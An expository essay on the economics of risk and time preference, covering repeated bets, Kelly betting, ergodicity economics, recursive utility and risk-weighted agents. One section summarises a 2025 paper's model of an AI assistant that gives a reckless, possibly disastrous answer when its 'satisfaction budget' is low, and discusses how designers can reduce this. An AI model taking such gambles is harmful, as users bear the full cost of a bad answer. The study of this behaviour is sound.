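Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalls offering some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. The series is attractive because it has an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot give this answer if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach along the way. Whatever the first 99 results were, the agent would refuse the hundredth bet, so it prefers 99 bets to a hundred. For the same reason it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. A loss over the whole series is unlikely, but the agent must also consider how large it could be, and the worst is now $10,000.

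Samuelson suspected that his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. A hundred coin tosses that each risk $1 to win $2 have the same maximum loss as one toss that risks $100 to win $200, but they are much safer. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, and each of the insurer's owners is safer only if twice as many owners share that loss. Lippman and Mamer similarly found that a risk-averse investor will join a large syndicate to make a series of favourable investments, even if he would not make any of them alone.

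Samuelson's theorem rests on a demanding premise, because an agent that refuses a small favourable bet across a wide range of wealth must be absurdly cautious about large bets, as in Rabin's result. Samuelson warned in a footnote that an agent might do well to accept a long series of bets if it would accept single bets once it was richer.

His colleague may have been such an agent. Suppose he counts each dollar below his starting wealth as 2.5 dollars and judges a series by its total. One bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets together are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = 25, so he accepts them. Samuelson's proof doesn't apply, because he refuses the single bet only when his wealth is within about $33 of where it started. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, credits Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel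 with an example of this kind from 1983.

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, explains that the probability of an overall loss falls exponentially as the series gets longer. An agent that always wants more money will therefore accept a long enough series if its disutility from increasingly large losses grows slowly enough by comparison.

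Some standard utility functions don't meet this condition. An agent with u(w) = −1/w, the power function with γ = 2, loses utility without limit as its wealth approaches zero. Whelan calculates that it needs $401 in wealth to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Agents like this can find a longer series harder to accept than a single bet.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

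The length of the series makes no difference at all to an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whose utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). If X is the result of one bet and S is the total of n independent bets like it, then

E[u(w + S)] = 1 − e^(−αw) × Mⁿ, where M = E[e^(−αX)].

The agent accepts if M is below 1 and refuses if M is above 1. M does not depend on the agent's wealth or the number of bets, so the agent accepts either every series or none.

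For Samuelson's bet, M equals 1 when α is about 0.48 per $100. An agent with α = 0.5 is slightly more cautious and would pay $1.65 to avoid one bet. It would pay $165 to avoid a hundred bets, even though taking them would almost certainly make it thousands of dollars richer. Large losses become very unlikely as the series gets longer, but the agent's disutility from them grows faster than their probability falls.

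The same is true of a risk-seeker with u(w) = e^(αw). With α = 0.5 per $100, it accepts a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $200, and it accepts a hundred of them even though it will almost certainly lose money. Repetition therefore doesn't push every agent towards risk neutrality about money. (This stability would also matter to anyone choosing a risk attitude to train into an artificial agent.)

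Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, claims that an agent whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or falls with wealth will always come to agree with expected value, given enough repetitions. This is too strong, because risk aversion can keep falling without ever falling far enough to change the agent's mind. For example, the utility function −e^(−v) − e^(−2v) has absolute risk aversion that falls steadily from 2 towards 1 as v rises. If the unit is $100, an agent with this function refuses every series of Samuelson's bets, because its risk aversion never falls to 0.48.

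### Risk-weighted agents

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that the caution of Buchak's risk-weighted agents mostly disappears over a lifetime. Take an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p². For this agent, the value of a gamble equals the expected result of the worse of two independent plays. One of Samuelson's bets is therefore worth −$25. In a series, the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the deduction for risk grows only with its square root. The agent refuses two bets, accepts three, and values a hundred at about $4,155. (Thoma gives a slightly lower figure, $4,005.)

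People face small gambles every day, usually one at a time, such as whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train, or whether to eat a bland lunch or one that might be great or unpleasant. Thoma assumes that a rational agent chooses resolutely, meaning that it picks the best plan for the whole series of choices at the start and carries it out. Thoma also assumes that the agent should try to decide as it would if it considered all its future choices together. Given both assumptions, a risk-weighted agent takes nearly every small favourable gamble, as an expected-value maximiser would.

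A defender of Buchak's theory could reject either assumption. The agent might predict its later choices and treat each one as a new problem. If it also knows which bet is the last, it will refuse all hundred, and it would pay up to the full value of the series to bind itself to accepting them. The defender could also allow the agent to consider its choices separately. Thoma replies that the agent would then accept or refuse the same bet depending on how it happened to group its decisions, so its risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk.

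Wilkinson agrees that repetition often has this effect but thinks it still allows risk aversion in many cases. Repetition never resolves a choice between options with equal expected value. A risk-averse agent prefers curing one person of blindness for certain to a coin flip between curing two and curing none, however often it faces the choice.

An agent may also need more repetitions than anyone could live through. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can cure one person for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, the gamble becomes the better plan only after about 2,540 repetitions. For the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p², Wilkinson mistakenly gives the number as 11, which understates the objection. Eleven gambles are worth only about 1.1 cures to this agent, while declining them all gives 11 cures for certain. The agent needs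 roughly (σ/m)²/3 repetitions, where σ is the gamble's standard deviation and m is its advantage in expected value. This gives about 3 for Samuelson's bet but about 320,000 for the donor.

Large decisions are a further exception. Some choices have stakes so high that a risk-averse agent will still prefer the safe option, however many small gambles lie ahead. Wilkinson mentions Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision whether to fund the contraceptive pill. Thoma claimed only that the theories agree when the stakes are small. A theory that differs from expected value maximisation on decisions like these is still a real alternative to it.

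### Do risk-seekers move to the middle too?

Wilkinson's theorem about risk-weighted agents covers every continuous risk function, including those of risk-seekers. A risk-seeker with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² values a gamble at the expected result of the better of two independent plays. The table compares this agent, offered a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $200, with the cautious agent offered Samuelson's bet.

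| Number of bets | Value of Samuelson's bets to the cautious agent | Value of the reversed bets to the risk-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | $25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | $12.50 |
| 3 | $9 | −$9 |
| 100 | $4,155 | −$4,155 |

The risk-seeker gives up its unfavourable bets at the same point at which the cautious agent takes up its favourable ones.

A risk-seeker with a convex utility function can change in the same way. Suppose an agent starts with nothing, has u(w) = w², and in each round chooses between a sure $60 and a coin flip for $100. For a single round it prefers the flip, which has an expected utility of 5,000, to the sure payment, which has a utility of 3,600. For three rounds it prefers the sure payments, which have a utility of 180² = 32,400, to three flips, which have an expected utility of 30,000.

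These agents become more moderate because the size of each bet stays fixed while the series gets longer. If an agent instead stakes everything it has each time, as in the double-or-nothing game, a single loss wipes out all its earlier winnings. The long-run argument assumes fixed bets, so it doesn't apply to the most alarming kind of risk-seeker.

### Bets that multiply

Suppose an agent can stake any fraction f of its wealth, at even money, on a coin that lands in its favour with probability 0.6. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The logarithm of its wealth is then a sum of independent results, so the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm. Over many rounds, the average growth in log wealth per round approaches

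g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2. An agent therefore gets the highest expected log growth, about 0.020 per round, by staking 20% of its wealth each time. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. An agent that stakes everything each time survives n rounds with probability 0.6ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for ten rounds.

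The table shows what happens to $1 after a hundred rounds.

| Stake each round | Expected log growth per round | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | Minus infinity | $0 | About $83 million |

The mean rises with the stake because a few enormous fortunes dominate it. An agent that stakes everything has less than one chance in 10²² of getting such a fortune.

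An agent that follows the Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, and in the long run it will almost certainly be richer than an agent that keeps to any other fixed stake. Hammarlid notes that some people therefore consider only logarithmic utility rational. Samuelson and Robert Merton called this another fallacy of large numbers, because in practice the number of rounds is always finite. Samuelson objected that an agent can be almost certain to end up richer under one policy and still have higher expected utility under another.

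This objection also applies to cautious agents, such as one with u(w) = −1/w. Each round of Kelly betting multiplies this agent's expected value of 1/w by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which is 1. The agent is so indifferent between a hundred rounds of Kelly betting and not betting, even though the betting would probably multiply its wealth several times. It does best with a stake of about 10% of its wealth. A power-utility agent with γ above 2 would rather not bet than follow the Kelly rule.

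More rounds would not change these preferences. For a power-utility agent making proportional bets, each round multiplies the expected value of w^(1−γ) by a factor that depends only on the stake, so the best stake is the same for one round as for a thousand. Similarly, the number of rounds does not affect a CARA agent's choices when the bets are fixed in size.

The agent also cannot just choose whichever option is more likely to leave it better off. Samuelson showed in 1963 that this rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose option X offers slightly more than an even chance of a small gain and otherwise a large loss, while option Z offers slightly more than an even chance of a small loss and otherwise a large gain. The rule ranks X above doing nothing and doing nothing above Z. But if X and Z are independent, it ranks Z above X, because Z turns out better almost three times in four.

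### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists have been using the wrong average. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time for one agent equals its average across many copies of the agent. Wealth in the proportional game is not ergodic. Under the Kelly rule, mean wealth across many players grows by 4% per round, but almost every player's wealth grows by only about 2% per round in the long run.

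Peters thinks that an agent should maximise the growth rate of its wealth over time, because it lives through only one history. It should then act as if its utility were linear when the results of its choices add up and logarithmic when they multiply. If he is right, the way wealth accumulates determines the rational attitude to risk, and what economists call a taste for caution is often a correct response to how wealth accumulates.

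The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in 2020 that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. An expected-utility maximiser can consider the whole distribution of its final wealth after any number of rounds, including the near-certain ruin from staking everything. The agent with u(w) = −1/w can know every growth rate in the table and still prefer to stake 10%.

Peters is right that an agent looking only at the mean may be badly surprised by what happens to it. But he still needs to explain why the agent should care about its growth rate rather than about how much wealth it ends up with. Living through only one history isn't enough of a reason, since the agent doesn't know in advance which one it will be.

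### When an agent can run out

An agent's choices can look cautious or reckless even if it is risk-neutral about its total reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that add up rewards over a fixed number of rounds but must stop if their budget falls to zero. This rule encourages risk-taking because an agent cannot lose more than its remaining budget, so it can ignore part of a very bad outcome. It also encourages caution because an agent that stops gives up the rewards of every later round.

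Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant has three possible replies.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10, counting losses only up to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
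| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer, because losing 100 is no worse for it than losing 10. With the same budget and many rounds left, it asks for more detail, because even a 5% chance of losing the rest of the conversation is now too high. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average reward. Its reward function is the same in all three cases.

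Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such an agent always chooses by average reward when its budget is large enough, and they give conditions under which a small budget makes it cautious or reckless. They call the reckless choices "risk seeking", but note that the term usually refers to the shape of the utility function. Their agents know every probability and plan perfectly, so the theorems may not describe real systems well.

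The assistant's recklessness can hurt a user who bears the full consequences of a disastrous answer. The designer can reduce this recklessness by increasing the reward for a neutral outcome, which makes asking for more detail more attractive, or by making the assistant plan over more rounds. Making the penalty larger doesn't help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 1,000 like a loss of 100.

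In this model, an agent with little left to lose and a long future ahead acts cautiously for the same reason that a patient agent refuses to risk its future for a fixed prize. Someone who saw only its choices could easily think it was averse to risk when it was actually concerned about its future.

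## Can attitudes to risk and to time be set independently?

In the standard model, discounted expected utility, the curvature of the utility function determines both an agent's attitude to risk and its attitude to uneven consumption over time. Since the 1970s, economists have developed several models that give each attitude its own parameter, but each model lacks some property of discounted expected utility. If rationality requires those properties, some combinations of attitudes may be irrational.

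### Good and bad periods that come together

Suppose a life has two periods, and a single fair coin flip at the start decides how both will go. Lottery A gives two good periods on heads and two bad ones on tails. Lottery B gives a good period and then a bad one on heads, and the reverse on tails. If g and b are the utilities of a good and a bad period, discounted expected utility values the lotteries as follows:

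A: ½(g + δg) + ½(b + δb) = ½(1 + δ)(g + b)

B: ½(g + δb) + ½(b + δg) = ½(1 + δ)(g + b)

The two values are equal for every u and every δ. An agent that prefers B is correlation-averse, because it dislikes having its bad periods come together. An agent that prefers A is correlation-seeking. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1952 and to later work on risk aversion over several goods.

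Stanca's own definition compares one coin flip that fixes consumption in every later period with a new flip in each period, much like the employer's two contracts in Sargent and Stachurski's example. This comparison is harder to interpret, because with the single flip the agent also learns its whole future on the first day. An agent that likes early news has a reason to prefer the single flip even if it dislikes persistent risks. Lotteries A and B differ only in correlation, because in both the agent learns everything at the same moment.

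An agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B is risk-seeking over its whole life. If g = 1, b = 0 and δ = 1, A gives a lifetime total of either 2 or 0, and B gives exactly 1. The agent would rather gamble between a life that is all good and one that is all bad than have a mixed life for certain. Discounted expected utility cannot describe this agent, or one that prefers B.

### A curve over the whole life

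Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman's work of 1974 on risk aversion with many goods suggests a direct remedy. The agent adds up discounted utility over its life as before, and then applies a second function, φ, to the total:

V = E[φ(u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + …)]

Without risk, φ has no effect on choices, so u and δ alone determine how the agent spreads consumption over time. With risk, the agent is correlation-averse if φ is concave and correlation-seeking if φ is convex.

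This model can describe an agent who seeks risk but prefers steady income over time. One example has u(c) = √c, φ(U) = U³ and δ = 1, with a life of two years. An income of 50 each year gives a lifetime utility of 14.1, and 100 followed by nothing gives 10, so the agent prefers the steady income. But it will exchange that income for a coin flip between 100 in both years and nothing in either, because the expected value of φ(U) is ½ × 20³ = 4,000 for the flip and 14.1³ ≈ 2,800 for the steady income.

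The drawback is that the past can affect later choices. Suppose φ(U) = U², and the agent must choose between 6 units of utility for certain and a coin flip between 10 and 0. If its life has been worth nothing so far, it compares 6² = 36 with ½ × 10² = 50 and takes the flip. If last year was worth 10 units, it compares 16² = 256 with ½ × (20² + 10²) = 250 and takes the sure thing, even though its options are the same.

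The agent could ignore the past and apply φ only to the years that remain, but then it would break its own plans. At the start of a life whose first year will be worth 10 units, it plans to take the sure 6 units in the second year. When the second year comes, it no longer counts the first, so it takes the flip instead. This violates time consistency, which requires an agent to carry out its earlier plan if nothing unexpected has happened since.

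If φ is exponential, with φ(U) = e^(kU), past utility H multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, e^(kH), so it cannot change their order. But discounting can still make the agent depart from its plan. At δ = 0.95, an agent planning a gamble for twenty years from now weights the utilities at stake by 0.36, which has the same effect as multiplying k by 0.36. If the agent restarts its calculation on the day of the gamble, it uses the full k and may choose differently. This problem also disappears if δ = 1.

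### A certainty equivalent for each period

Larry Selden proposed another approach in 1978 and extended it to many periods in joint work the same year. The agent first replaces the risky consumption of each period with the sure amount it considers equally good, using a function v for risk. It then adds up the utilities of these sure amounts, using u and δ for time:

V = u(c₀) + δ·u(ĉ₁) + δ²·u(ĉ₂) + …, where ĉₜ = v⁻¹(E[v(cₜ)])

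The separation is complete, because u and v can be any two increasing functions. But the agent considers each period's risk separately and so ignores how the risks are connected. It is indifferent between lotteries A and B because under both, each period has an even chance of being good or bad. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang 2021) treats this as a case of narrow bracketing, which means evaluating each of several risks in isolation.

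The agent also breaks its plans. Suppose it cares only about total consumption when there is no risk (u(c) = c and δ = 1), but is risk-averse within each year (v(c) = log c), so it values an even chance of two amounts at their geometric mean. A coin flip will decide its income for two years. If the coin lands heads, it gets 100 in both years. If tails, it can choose between 50 in both years and 10 in the first and 100 in the second.

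| Choice on tails | Value before the flip | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50, then 50 | √(100 × 50) + √(100 × 50) = 141.4 | 100 |
| 10, then 100 | √(100 × 10) + √(100 × 100) = 131.6 | 110 |

Before the flip, the agent plans to take 50 in both years, because an income of 10 would make the first year very risky. Once the coin lands on tails, no risk remains, and the agent switches to the larger total. It has learned only that the coin landed on tails, which its plan already allowed for.

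### Recursive utility

David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a model in 1978 that keeps plans consistent by working backward from the future. In each period the agent combines its present utility with a risk-adjusted value of everything that follows:

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + δ·φ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)])

Epstein and Zin gave the model its most widely used form in 1989. Up to a change of scale, it is

Vₜ^s = (1 − δ)·cₜ^s + δ·(E[Vₜ₊₁^a])^(s/a)

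The number s determines only how the agent spreads consumption over time, with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1/(1 − s). The number a determines the agent's attitude to risk, with relative risk aversion of 1 − a. If a = s, the agent ranks plans by discounted expected utility.

This agent cares about when it learns the result of a gamble, even if it cannot use the information. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) illustrates this with a coin toss that takes place in either period 1 or period 2. Consumption is certain in periods 0 and 1, and the toss determines whether it is permanently high or permanently low from period 2 onward.

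In one example, consumption is 100 in periods 0 and 1, and then either 100 or 25 forever. With s = ½, δ = 0.9 and a = −1, relative risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution both equal 2. When a = −1, the risk-adjusted value of an even chance of two amounts is their harmonic mean.

If the toss happens in period 2, the agent in period 1 faces an even chance of 100 or 25, worth 40. Combining this with consumption of 100 gives √V₁ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × √40 = 6.69. Period 0 adds no risk, so √V₀ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6.69 = 7.02, and V₀ is 49.3.

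If the toss is in period 1, the agent learns the outcome while it still has a period of good consumption left. On heads, V₁ is 100. On tails, √V₁ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so V₁ is 30.25. The harmonic mean of 100 and 30.25 is 46.4, so √V₀ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × √46.4 = 7.13, and V₀ is 50.9. The agent would therefore give up about 3% of its consumption in every period to have the toss one period earlier.

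The next table repeats the calculation for three values of a. Epstein and colleagues allow only values below 1, but the formula also works in this example for the risk-seeker with a = 2.

| Agent | Value with the early toss | Value with the late toss |
|---|---|---|
| a = −1 (more risk-averse) | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| a = ½ (standard model) | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| a = 2 (risk-seeking) | 76.3 | 77.7 |

The agent prefers the early toss if and only if its relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of its elasticity of substitution, that is, if a < s. The risk-seeker would give up about 1.8% of its consumption to delay the toss.

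Recursive utility also allows an agent to care about correlation. According to Stanca, such an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A whenever φ is concave. An agent that always likes early news is averse to persistent risk, in Stanca's sense, if and only if the relative risk aversion of φ never falls as utility rises. The Epstein-Zin form meets this condition.

### The price of knowing early

In the models that economists use to explain stock prices, agents would give up much more than three per cent, the figure for a coin toss, to have risk resolved early. Epstein and colleagues asked what share of its consumption an agent would give up, now and in every later period, to have all of its risk resolved in the next period. The risk was about consumption itself, so resolving it early would not help the agent plan better.

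| How consumption grows | Risk aversion | Elasticity of substitution | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent changes each month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Persistent changes in the growth rate | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| The same, with changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters with a fixed probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters with a changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

An agent would give up more consumption to remove risk or to learn the outcome early when changes in growth persist, because a fall in growth today then also lowers expected growth in many later periods. With persistent growth, constant volatility and risk aversion of 7.5, the agent would give up 48% of its consumption to remove the risk and 23% just to learn the outcome early.

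Epstein and colleagues find these figures implausible, though they admit that introspection is subjective. One defence is that the agent has some planning problem that the model leaves out, but they would want a concrete story before believing that this could justify such large payments. Recursive utility can't represent anxiety about waiting, which is another possible defence. An anxious agent would mind a risk more when it had longer to wait, so its willingness to bear the risk would change with time, and recursive utility doesn't allow this kind of inconsistency. They also mention that many people choose not to learn the results of medical tests, even though the information would be useful.

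Patience makes the price higher still. When the elasticity of substitution is 1 and monthly growth in consumption is independent with variance σ², their formula for the share is

1 − exp[−½ × (risk aversion − 1) × δ²σ²/(1 − δ²)]

With risk aversion of 10 and the monthly δ of 0.998, the formula implies that the agent would give up about 8% of what it has to get the news early. With a monthly δ of 0.9998 it would give up more than half, and the share approaches 100% as δ approaches 1. An agent with risk aversion below 1 would instead give up a share to delay the news, and that share also approaches 100% as δ approaches 1. Although a and δ are separate numbers in the formula, attitude to risk has a much larger effect on how much an agent would give up to change the timing of news when the agent is more patient.

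People don't seem to follow the Epstein-Zin model. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) reports that roughly 40% of subjects in a 2022 experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer were indifferent to when they learned the result. The prices that the model predicted from each subject's attitudes to risk and time were negatively correlated with the prices subjects were willing to pay.

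### Three properties that conflict

Kubler and colleagues explain why these drawbacks keep appearing. Economists would like a model in which agents carry out their plans, have separate attitudes to risk and time, and are indifferent to when they learn the results of gambles. For general choice spaces, where an agent may face any risky plan, the standard models cannot combine all three.

The argument relies on Kreps and Porteus's result that recursive utility, which guarantees time consistency, reduces to a form of expected utility if the agent is indifferent to the timing of news. Expected utility doesn't have two independent parts for risk and time, so the two attitudes can't be set independently. Selden's model allows them to be set independently and is compatible with indifference to timing, but without time consistency. Kihlstrom and Mirman's agent is indifferent to timing and can keep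 to its plans if it remembers its past, but its attitude to risk in one year depends on how good its other years are.

Kubler and colleagues then look for conditions under which Selden's agent does carry out its plans. They consider a consumer who decides in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Both u and v must be power functions (or logarithms), though their exponents can differ. The best available portfolio must also have the same certainty-equivalent return in a given period whatever has happened before. The consumer then spends the same fraction of its wealth after good news as after bad news, so it has no reason to revise its plan. The condition on returns is both necessary and sufficient for such power functions.

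Under the same conditions, Selden's consumer and an Epstein-Zin consumer with the same u and v make identical choices, even though only one of them would pay for early news. This is because the plans they would disagree about are never available in markets of this kind. If someone offered to settle their risks early, their choices would differ again.

The conflict can also be small when the conditions fail. In a sixty-year simulation based on historical returns, a consumer with risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of substitution of up to 0.75 lost at most about 1% of its consumption because it couldn't commit to its first plan. At an elasticity of 1.5, the loss was about 7% (the paper's introduction gives 4%). In other simulations, losses were slightly larger for more patient consumers. All of these consumers were risk-averse, so the results don't show that a risk-seeker's plans would be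 nearly consistent.

Another solution is to describe the agent's options in less detail. Zhang considers preferences over lotteries that specify what the agent receives in each period but not when it learns the result. On this domain, Zhang proposes a model that combines separation and indifference to timing with a recursive structure. The agent replaces later risk with a certainty equivalent that depends on what happened earlier and then applies a Kihlstrom-Mirman curve to the result.

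*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) uses a recursive model that replaces the average over future outcomes with a quantile, such as the median. The lower the quantile, the more cautious the agent. A separate parameter controls substitution over time. Moving a single coin toss earlier makes no difference to this agent, because rescaling every outcome in the same order-preserving way doesn't change which outcome is at the quantile. But the agent ignores most of the possible outcomes. If it uses the 0.9 quantile, it values an 85% chance of ruin and a 15% chance of a fortune the same as a certain fortune.

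### Plans that are worse in every state

A further requirement, monotonicity, is that an agent should never choose a plan that gives it a worse life than another plan would, however events turn out. "Worse" is judged by the agent's own ranking of lives without risk. The Epstein-Zin model can violate this requirement, even though it seems very weak.

Take the agent from the coin-toss example (a = −1, s = ½, δ = 0.9) and give it a life of two years. It values a life without risk at √c₀ + 0.9 × √c₁, and it values a coin flip over c₁ by using the harmonic mean of the two amounts in place of c₁. One coin decides the second year under both of these plans:

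| | First year | Second year | Lifetime utility on heads | Lifetime utility on tails | Value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 100 | 100 or 1 | 19.0 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Plan 2 | 25 | 225 or 36 | 18.5 | 10.4 | 12.1 |

The agent would choose Plan 1 if it knew the coin would land on heads, and also if it knew the coin would land on tails. Since it doesn't know, it chooses Plan 2. The utility gap between a good and a bad second year is the same under both plans, but the agent minds the gap less when both outcomes are higher. It therefore gives up so much now to be richer in the second year that it is worse off overall whichever way the coin lands.

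*On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) describes every preference that is both recursive and monotone when the horizon is infinite. This class includes Uzawa-Epstein preferences, in which the discount factor may depend on consumption, and risk-sensitive preferences, in which φ is exponential. The class excludes several models that Epstein, Zin and Philippe Weil proposed.

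The example suggests why exponential functions remain possible. Suppose an agent moves a sure amount of utility from one period to the next, adjusted for discounting, so that its lifetime total in each state is unchanged. A monotone agent must be indifferent to this, but it can be only if the amount it deducts for later risk does not depend on how much utility it will have later. That is, its risk aversion about utility must be constant. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that don't know the probabilities. If their preferences are monotone and recursive, adding a sure amount to every outcome must raise the value of a prospect by that amount.

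Monotonicity restricts the form of an agent's risk attitude but not its strength or direction. In the exponential model, φ can be −e^(−kx) for a cautious agent or e^(kx) for a risk-seeking one, with any positive k, so a patient agent can still be risk-seeking. Monotonicity does make some predictions clearer. Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, prove that with monotone recursive preferences, greater risk aversion always increases saving when income is uncertain. High saving may therefore come from patience or from aversion to income risk.

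### How people divide money over time

In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger tested whether one utility function can describe both choices about risk and choices about time. They asked subjects to divide a budget between a sooner and a later payment, at various exchange rates. In some rounds both payments were certain. In others each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, and the experimenters drew separately for each one.

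Under discounted expected utility, this change should not matter. A division of x now and y later is worth p·u(x) + p·δ·u(y), where p is the chance of each payment. Since p multiplies both terms, the best division is the same at p = 1 and p = ½. But subjects often put the whole budget into one payment when both were certain, and spread it more evenly when both were uncertain. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people have a special preference for certainty and evaluate certain and uncertain payments with different utility functions.

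The *American Economic Review* published several comments in 2015 that offered other explanations. Stephen Cheung pointed out that separate draws give people a reason to diversify, since splitting the budget makes them less likely to end up with nothing. When he used a single draw for both payments, the effect fell by about half. When he replaced the divisible budget with a list of choices between two fixed payments, it disappeared. Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong also varied how the risks were related and concluded that their subjects had separate attitudes to risk and substitution, as in the Epstein-Zin model, rather than a special taste for certainty. Thomas Epper and Helga Fehr-Duda argued that unequal weighting of probabilities, as in Buchak's theory, could explain the original results.

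Cheung's result seems especially important, because discounted expected utility implies that correlation between the payments makes no difference. Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment is good evidence against the standard model as a description of people, but it doesn't show that a special preference for certainty explains the results. It also cannot show how a rational agent should divide the budget. Someone who spreads the money to avoid getting nothing is not obviously making a mistake.

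### Which requirements bind a rational agent?

Separate parameters for risk and time are useful because they let economists change one attitude while holding the other fixed. But an agent isn't irrational just because one parameter describes both attitudes. Indifference to correlation is also mainly a convenience. It lets economists evaluate each period separately and add up the results, but it would require a person not to care whether her misfortunes all came together.

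A model is also easier to solve if the past never matters, but rationality doesn't seem to require this. Someone who has already had many good years may reasonably take fewer risks with the rest. An agent that considers its whole life, including the past, can still carry out every plan it makes if it remembers what has happened to it.

The case for time consistency is stronger. In the example, someone could charge Selden's agent a fee to arrange the plan of 50 and 50 and another fee to undo it after tails. The agent could protect itself by sticking to its original plan, but it would then be acting against its current preferences. Either way, it has a practical reason to want consistency. An agent that cares only about its consumption also has good reason to be indifferent to news it cannot use. If it dislikes waiting, the waiting is part of what happens to it and belongs in its utility function.

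Of these conditions, monotonicity has the strongest claim to be a requirement of rationality. Even Buchak's theory, which rejects much of expected utility theory, rules out preferring a prospect that is worse in every state. A defender of the Epstein-Zin agent would need to explain what the agent gains from Plan 2 when it knows it would have chosen Plan 1 whichever way the coin landed.

A patient risk-seeker can meet all of these stronger requirements. Take an agent with a long but finite life, δ = 1 and the exponential curve φ(U) = e^(kU). It maximises expected utility over whole lives, carries out its plans, doesn't care when news arrives and never chooses a plan that is worse in every state. The past doesn't affect its choices either. (This doesn't contradict Kubler and colleagues, because the exponential form ties the agent's attitude to risk in each period to u, so the two functions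 are not fully independent.)

The two parameters can be set separately, but their effects still depend on each other. Suppose every year of life is worth one unit of utility, and the agent can exchange a guaranteed 100 years for a gamble that gives either 200 years or immediate death. The table gives the smallest chance of 200 years that the agent would accept.

| Attitude to risk over the whole life | δ = 0.95 | δ = 1 |
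|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 99.4% | 50% |
| Risk-seeking, with k = 0.1 | 98.6% | 0.0045% |

The risk-seeker is almost as careful as the risk-neutral agent at δ = 0.95, but at δ = 1, with the same k, it will give up a century of life for a 1 in 22,000 chance of two centuries. At δ = 0.95 a life can never be worth more than 20 units, and the exponential curve over that range makes little difference to this choice. Without discounting, a two-century life is worth 200 units, where the curve is extremely steep.

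## What changes when the timing of events is uncertain?

When the timing of events is uncertain, an agent's attitude to risk affects how much weight it gives to the future, which makes its risk attitude harder to distinguish from its time discounting. The risk-seeker that would trade a certain century of life for a 1 in 22,000 chance of two centuries knew how long each possible life would last, but most agents don't know when they will end or when the things they are waiting for will arrive.

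### A steady chance of ending

Suppose an agent faces a constant hazard rate h, so its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−ht). Even with no pure time preference, it weights a benefit at t by e^(−ht), as if it were certain to survive but discounted the future at the rate h. Menahem Yaari analyzed how an uncertain lifetime affects a consumer's saving in 1965, and the basic result is that the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. With a hazard of 1% a year and pure time preference of 2%, the agent discounts at 3%.

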